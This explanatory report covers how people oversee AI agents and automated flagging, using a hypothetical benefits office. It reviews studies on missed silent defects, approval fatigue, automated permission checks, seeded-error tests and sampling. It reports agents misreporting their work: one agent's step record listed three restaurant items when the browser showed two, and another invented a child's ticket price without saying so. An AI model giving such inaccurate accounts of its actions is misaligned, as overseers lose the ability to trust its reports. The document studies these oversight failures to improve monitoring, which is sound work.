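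Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, the code had an error that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

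Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily show this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants could also find the error by reading the code closely. The 43 unsuccessful tasks ended in these ways:

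| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made further checks that were too general | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The participant's testing produced evidence of the defect in only nine of the 43 cases. The other participants had some reason to feel confident, since nothing they tried had gone wrong. Some had asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests. In the example office, an operator who asked the agent to recalculate the warehouse worker's income would get the same wrong figure, because the calculation would still include the April wages.

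Participants did better in the second half of the experiment, after they had seen their results from the first. They fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, although they were no more likely to make extra checks. More of their checks concerned the task's requirements, and they were better at interpreting what those checks showed. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak.

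Programming skill seemed to help, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. These results suggest the office should choose reviewers who know benefits work well, even if they have never used an agent. However, the tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% is not a reliable general detection rate.

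### What a long record of steps hides

In principle, an operator could find the April wages in a full record of the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps in text and screenshots.

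In the first study, participants used the agent to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant read and believed the agent's record, which listed three items added to a restaurant order, although the browser showed only two.

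The second study compared three shorter displays of an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its steps, a written summary with links to evidence, and a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the list.

Each display came with different questions, so differences in question difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers are more informative. Several wrote that the process looked reasonable or logical. But a flowchart can show that an agent looked up ticket prices without showing that it invented one of them.

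In the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with this new display, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary record. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, a difference of two judgments out of 48. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it.

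Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green check marks contributed to this false confidence. The display put a check mark beside each requirement that the agent's record described as met, even if the record was wrong. The example office should therefore show a check mark only where its own software has compared a figure with a record. It should also show what the agent looked for and did not find. One participant gave this information as the main reason for preferring the list of requirements and assumptions.

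### How approvals wear people down

Many agents ask for permission before individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, warns that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approval fatigue is part of a larger problem, that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an agent have to pursue their own goal while judging its plans and requests, and the agent produces more information than they can read, so they start to rely on shortcuts. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at it, as Bainbridge warned about automated plants. Finally, if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, careless approvals could reward confident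 plans that are easy to skim.

There is good evidence that developers take shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits and drafted plans with their agents beforehand, but rarely watched the agents work. Afterwards, many treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They found the code hard to understand because they had not written it. When they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts too.

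These interviews don't show that the developers' judgment got worse over time. Mitchell and colleagues base that claim on research into other kinds of automation, people's own accounts, and early findings such as a study of brain activity during essay writing. Their suggestion that training could reward careless approval is plausible, but the effect has not been measured.

They also answer two objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent prompts them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but argue that people seldom study them in detail and may trust the agent more just because it provides them. The false confidence in the third Magentic-UI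 study supports this reply.

They propose asking for approval only before consequential actions, grouping related actions into one review, and using software for checks that need no judgment. They also want organisations to rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI.

### Fewer approvals, in better places

Some companies have replaced many human approvals with automated checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people exercise judgment when a decision is worth their attention.

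To test what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Human approval added very little to the automated check. Testers refused only six commands that the check had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

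Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if customers can leave it running for longer. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Gomes and McPeak, who write for the coding-tool company Cursor, also argue that people stop reading after repeated requests, but Cursor sells an alternative too.

An automated check can detect a dangerous command, such as one to delete a database. More importantly for the example office, the check would need evidence that the agent lacked to detect a wrong assumption about whether the warehouse worker earned anything in April. Even for software, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

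Zhou and colleagues studied when AI agents should stop for a person to check their work. They had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. A mathematical model set the timing of the checks by weighing the time a check would take against the expected time to find and redo faulty work. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with these intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

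Checking the agent's work during the task, rather than only at the end, shortened the task by about 29% when the agent's error came early, because the agent had fewer later steps to redo. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Nearly every task contained an error and the model counted only time, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would catch rare errors or ones that harm somebody else.

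Suppose the example office's agent takes 12 actions on each application. If it asked permission for every one, an operator with ten flagged applications a day would get 120 requests, too many to review carefully. The office could instead ask for two approvals per application, or 20 a day. The first would come after the agent has gathered the documents, when the operator confirms the applicant's income for each month. The operator could then find the April wages before the agent bases a refusal on them. The second would come before the decision takes effect.

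The agent can read the applicant's records without an operator's approval, as long as the office's software blocks it from other people's. Sending messages needs more care. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, names sent communications, payments and permanent deletions as examples of irreversible actions that should require human approval. The office could approve one standard letter in advance, asking employers for a missing payslip, and require an operator to approve any other message.

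IMDA also recommends blocking an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. That is sensible for a letter or a refusal. But if the agent has drafted a release, blocking it leaves the applicant without money, so the office should pass the application to another operator the same day.

### What the operator should see before approving

IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear, state the risk, and leave out long logs. If the warehouse worker's April wages got past the first approval, the second request could look like this:

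| Part of the request | What the operator reads |
|---|---|
| Action | Refuse the application and send the attached letter. |
| Effect | The applicant will not get the payment that is now on hold. |
| Assumption | April wages were €1,400, as in March. **No document supports this.** If April wages were €0, the applicant qualifies. |
| Not found | April payslip. The agent searched the payroll feed and the applicant's uploads. Nobody has asked the employer. |
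| Original records | March payslip: €1,400. Application form: "My job ended on 31 March." |
| Can the office undo it? | It cannot recall the letter. It can reverse the refusal on appeal, but the applicant would have no payment until then. |
| Choices | Correct the April wages, ask the employer, approve or reject. |

The office's software should show the operator the action and the original records directly, without using the agent's description of them. Otherwise an operator could make the same mistake as the participant who believed the record of the restaurant order. The operator should be able to read the actual payslip and letter. The agent's written reasons are not evidence, but they can appear below the records.

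The list of assumptions is harder to make reliable, because the agent may omit the one that matters. The software can partly make up for this by marking every figure in the calculation that has no source document. It would mark the April wages even if the agent had not listed them as an assumption. It would not catch a figure taken from the wrong document, such as the payslip of somebody with the same name, so the operator still has to open the documents that decide the case.

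Operators also need to be able to change the draft. If the employer confirms that the job ended, the operator enters €0 for April and the agent recalculates the income. The screen should then highlight every difference between the old and new drafts so that the operator, unlike the developers, doesn't have to reread everything. The software should find these differences by comparing the two drafts, because the agent's summary could leave one out.

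A request like this should make reviews faster, so a manager may want to shorten the 30 minutes allowed for each flagged application. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped, but some checks cannot be rushed. Phoning the warehouse might take ten minutes, and an operator with only ten minutes for the whole application would be tempted to approve the refusal instead.

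## Testing whether the oversight catches errors

An office can improve its screens, controls and workloads and still not know whether its operators catch errors. The public may not press it to find out, because human review reassures people even when it is superficial. HKU Law (2026) describes two experiments in which 7,651 people judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. The difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, although among Black liberals it only shrank.

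### Two standards for success

A test of oversight has to compare the system alone, people alone, and both together. Schlicker and colleagues describe two standards. The first requires people and the system together to do better than the system alone, and the second requires them to do no worse than people without the system. In the heart-sound experiment, participants missed the first standard while the AI performed well, and missed the second once it performed badly.

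The example office can estimate how well people do alone because its operators decide 200 randomly chosen applications a month without seeing the system's result. Suppose over six months they wrongly stop 3% of the honest applicants and miss 30% of the applications that need action. At those rates, they would wrongly stop 288 people and miss 120 problems across 10,000 applications, for a total of 408 errors. The system alone would make 800 errors if operators accepted every flag. To meet both standards, the operators and the system together must therefore make no more than 408 errors.

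### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

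The outcome depended strongly on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

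Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They found performance losses in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as operators do, and better results in tasks where people created something. Showing explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

The average does not reliably predict how any one office will do, because results varied greatly between experiments. Most experiments also measured overall performance, so a person who caught the few most harmful errors but made some good outputs worse would count as a failure.

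The pattern is the same with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Gains over people alone were also larger where the AI gave explanations, unlike in the 2024 analysis. Both of these findings are exploratory. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

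In the example office, the system sorts 10,000 applications and the operators decide individual ones. This division of labour makes the office more like the bird experiment than the hotel reviews, as long as operators can get evidence that the model lacks.

### Telling right from wrong, and leaning one way

An operator can avoid one type of error without overseeing anything, either by confirming every flag and so never releasing a payment by mistake, or by releasing every payment and so never leaving an honest person waiting. Signal detection theory distinguishes between the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and the tendency to favour one answer. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to human oversight.

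In the example office, a hit is the release of a wrong flag, and a false alarm is the release of a right one. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

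The first result, d′, measures sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check other models' work, describes it as how different flawed work looks from sound work to the overseer. If d′ is zero, operators release right flags as readily as wrong ones. The second result, c, measures which way operators lean. If it is positive, operators need strong evidence before they release a payment, so they lean towards the system. Some researchers use the opposite sign, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), where a negative c means a tendency to accept the AI's advice. An office that reports c should therefore state what it counted as a hit.

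### A test with 200 old flags

A seeded-error test places cases with known wrong outputs among real ones. The example office uses 200 old flags, and it knows from tax records or appeals that 60 were wrong and 140 were right. It changes the names and dates and adds the files to the operators' queues over three months. The test takes about 33 of the office's 53 spare hours a month. Operators know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are part of one. Their answers don't affect any real person's payment.

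The wrong flags should include false zeros, out-of-date records, one-off payments and delivery work, and some should be harder to catch than others. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted 26 wrong scores among an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked 12 experienced teachers how far they agreed with each score. The teachers caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points on a five-point scale, and 55% of those off by four. A test with only obvious errors would therefore make the oversight look better than it is. The study also left out errors that nobody could have verified from the video, and the office should use only errors that an operator could find by checking the file or making a phone call.

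Suppose the operators produce these results:

| | Released | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 wrong flags | 42 | 18 |
| 140 right flags | 12 | 128 |

The hit rate is 70%, and the false-alarm rate is 8.6%. Z(0.70) is 0.52 and Z(0.086) is −1.37, so d′ is about 1.9 and c is about 0.4. The operators can tell wrong flags from right ones fairly well, but they are biased towards accepting the system's flags.

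At these rates, they would release 490 of the 700 wrong flags in a normal month, but would still hold the payments of 210 people whose applications have nothing wrong with them. They would also mistakenly release about 26 of the 300 right flags. With the 100 wrong passes, the total is about 336 errors, which meets both standards.

The office can't be sure of that yet. With 60 wrong flags, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 57% to 80%. If the true rate is below about 60%, the operators and the system together would make more errors than the operators alone. If the office repeated the test with 60 more wrong flags and got the same rate, the interval would narrow to between 61% and 77%, which would settle the question if its estimate for the operators alone is accurate.

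Each operator sees only 12 of the wrong flags, which is far too few to compare individuals. An operator who caught seven could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 32% to 81%.

The leaning matters because the office may be able to change it without making anyone better at the job. If d′ stayed the same, a different leaning would change the monthly results as follows:

| Leaning (c) | Honest people still held | Right flags lost |
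|---|---|---|
| 0.4, as measured | 210 | 26 |
| 0 | 120 | 52 |
| −0.4, towards release | 62 | 88 |

Since seven in ten flags are wrong, operators would make the fewest errors if they leaned towards release. The office could encourage this by making releases as easy as confirmations and by telling operators how often flags are wrong. A low d′ would need a different remedy, such as better evidence on the screen or more time to telephone employers.

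### Checking the passes

Testing only flagged applications does not measure errors among the 9,000 that the system passes. In a simulation of errors in US food benefits, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) found that reviewing only the AI's flags would bring 21 jurisdictions to their target, even if the AI found every error it was capable of detecting. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, would raise that number to 27.

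Suppose the example office checks 200 passed applications a month, chosen at random. Its operators already review enough of them, because they check 90 and decide about 180 more without seeing the system's result. With 100 wrong passes among 9,000, a sample of 200 should contain about two, but in roughly one month in nine it would contain none.

A month without errors is therefore weak evidence, because it could occur even with about 135 wrong passes, more than the office really has. Finding two errors is not much more informative. If the number of wrong passes doubled to 200, the sample would still contain two or fewer about one month in five. Over a year, the office would check 2,400 applications and expect to find about 27 errors, enough for a useful estimate.

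Operators will also miss some of the errors in the sample, because people overlook rare problems. The ten files with known problems that the office mixes in each month help correct for this. If operators usually find seven of the ten, and they find 19 errors in the samples over a year, the samples probably contained about 27.

### Numbers that mislead on their own

Override rates are easy to collect, but they can't replace a test because they don't measure whether operators override the right flags. At their rates in the test, operators in the example office would release 516 of 1,000 flagged people. Operators who released 516 at random would have the same override rate, but they would free only about 361 of the 700 honest people and would also release about 155 people who were flagged correctly.

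How often operators change their decisions can reveal little about whether they notice errors. In the study by Dong and colleagues, teachers rated videos before they saw the AI's scores, so leaving a rating alone was often the right response to a wrong score. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct scores, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they changed their own ratings in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17% after seeing a correct score, so the changes alone would have suggested that they hardly noticed the errors.

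Review time alone is also a poor measure of oversight. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who saw an AI's recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average. Those who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation took 48.5 seconds and were not significantly more accurate. The recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people needed before they accepted a theme, but measuring only time and accuracy would have missed this effect. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but they were no more or less inclined to accept a theme. A very short review can still be a warning sign, because someone who spends three seconds on a payslip cannot have read it.

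Operators' impressions can also be wrong. Participants in the heart-sound experiment lost confidence even though their unaided answers were no worse, and people who reviewed a coding agent's work were often confident in code that was still faulty. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who more readily accepted an AI's biased advice made more errors but tended to find the advice more helpful. In a staff survey, the highest ratings could therefore come from the operators whose oversight is worst.

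These numbers become useful when compared with the results of a seeded-error test. If reviewers catch a smaller share of the seeded errors and review times have halved, the office can investigate the shorter reviews as a likely cause.

### Harsh marks from a machine

A test also has to cover errors in both directions, because people may treat them differently. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a score of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an algorithm had.

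| Score the teachers checked | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's score | Average distance, algorithm's score |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Goulas and colleagues call this distance the "grading fairness gap", though it measures the error in one student's mark, not a difference between groups. For harsh scores, the gap was 22% larger with the algorithm after they adjusted for differences between the teachers, compared with about 14% in the table's unadjusted averages. For lenient scores, the difference could easily be due to chance.

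The effect on harsh scores seemed strongest among younger teachers and those most confident with technology, although the group comparisons are uncertain. This is a reason not to choose operators for their enthusiasm about computers. The teachers apparently let the algorithm's harsh scores stand partly because they thought it was competent, but this explanation is tentative because they answered the questions about its competence after marking.

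Each teacher marked only one exercise, in a survey, and the mark affected no real student. The task was also much simpler than most oversight, since teachers could work out the fair mark just by counting. The effect could be larger or smaller in real cases, which are more ambiguous.

A wrong flag hurts an honest applicant, and a wrong pass lets through an application that should have been flagged. The example office should report separately how well operators catch each kind of error, because good results on wrong passes would not show that operators protect honest applicants.

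### The EDPS checklist as an inspection list

Testing people takes time and expertise, so many organisations will prefer a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that an organisation can satisfy a checklist without having effective oversight. They also note that experiments are expensive and that results from one workplace may not apply in another. They suggest combining checklists with experiments.

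The EDPS checklist of May 2026 is suitable for this because several of its items call for measurements. An inspector could use its main items like this in the example office:

| Checklist item | What to ask for | Evidence that it helps people catch errors |
|---|---|---|
| Training with known failures and on automation bias | Operators' decisions on practice files | Mixed. Warnings can make people copy an AI's bias less, but trained physicians still followed wrong advice. |
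| Plain-language reasons and confidence scores | How often flags in each band are right | Mixed. Reasons help most when they make an answer easy to check. |
| More than one independent reviewer for high-stakes decisions | Proof that the second reviewer did not see the first answer | Indirect, from breast screening |
| Regular decisions without the system | Results of the 200 unaided decisions a month | Needed for comparison. Its effect on skill is uncertain. |
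| Workload limits, rotation and breaks | Error rates early and late in each block | Good for watching dials and screens, little for case files |
| Authority to stop the system without reprisal | The written promise, and the last rehearsal | Real cases where staff lacked it, but no trials |
| Planted anomalies | Hit and false-alarm rates, with the number of cases | Experiments in which added targets helped people find similar ones |
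| Samples of both positive and negative outcomes | Errors found among passed applications | The arithmetic of sampling. Reviews of flags cannot find wrong passes. |
| Targets for error detection and override frequency | The detection rate first | Detection measures the goal directly. Override frequency does not. |
| Written roles, skills lists and refreshers for managers | Names and dates | None directly, though they make it clear who must act |

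The inspector should start with the planted anomalies and the samples, because they show whether the rest is working. If operators catch few errors, the other items can help the inspector find out why. Complete documentation should not offset a bad result.

The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of the decision log. In the example office, that would be 1,000 decisions a month. Reviewing them fully would take 500 hours, as long as reviewing all the flags, so it is more realistic to review 200 passed applications and regularly run a seeded-error test.

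The checklist has no pass mark, so the office has to set its own. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends documenting the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in the test plan. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

### When a failed test should end the deployment

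The office should write down what counts as failure before it sees any results, because a manager who has seen them can nearly always find a reason to continue. A failure should not always end the deployment. If operators can tell wrong flags from right ones but agree with the system too often, the office can change the screen or the instructions and test again. In the meantime, it should stop letting flags hold up payments.

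It should end the deployment if any of these problems remains after one round of repairs and a second test:

- Operators release right flags about as often as wrong ones, so their decisions add nothing.
- The whole interval for the hit rate lies below 60%, where operators would do better without the system. A result of 27 out of 60 would meet this condition, with an interval of 33% to 58%.
- The oversight fails one group. The 42 releases in the test could consist of 33 of 37 people with one employer but only 9 of 23 people with several small incomes.
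- The office cannot find out which past flags were wrong, so it has no way to test its operators.

The second condition compares the operators' work with and without the system, but five people can't decide 10,000 applications a month. The office's realistic alternative is to pay everyone provisionally and check 3,000 applications afterwards, starting with the 1,100 people who have several small incomes, because their applications most often need action. If operators found every problem in the files they checked, they would find about 164 of the 400 wrong payments, compared with 120 if they chose files at random. About 236 would go undiscovered, but no honest applicant would wait. With the system and the oversight measured in the test, about 126 wrong payments go undiscovered, roughly 110 fewer, but 210 honest people don't get their money. A seeded-error test can supply these figures, but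 the head of the office has to decide whether finding the extra wrong payments justifies holding up the honest ones, and defend that decision to the applicants.
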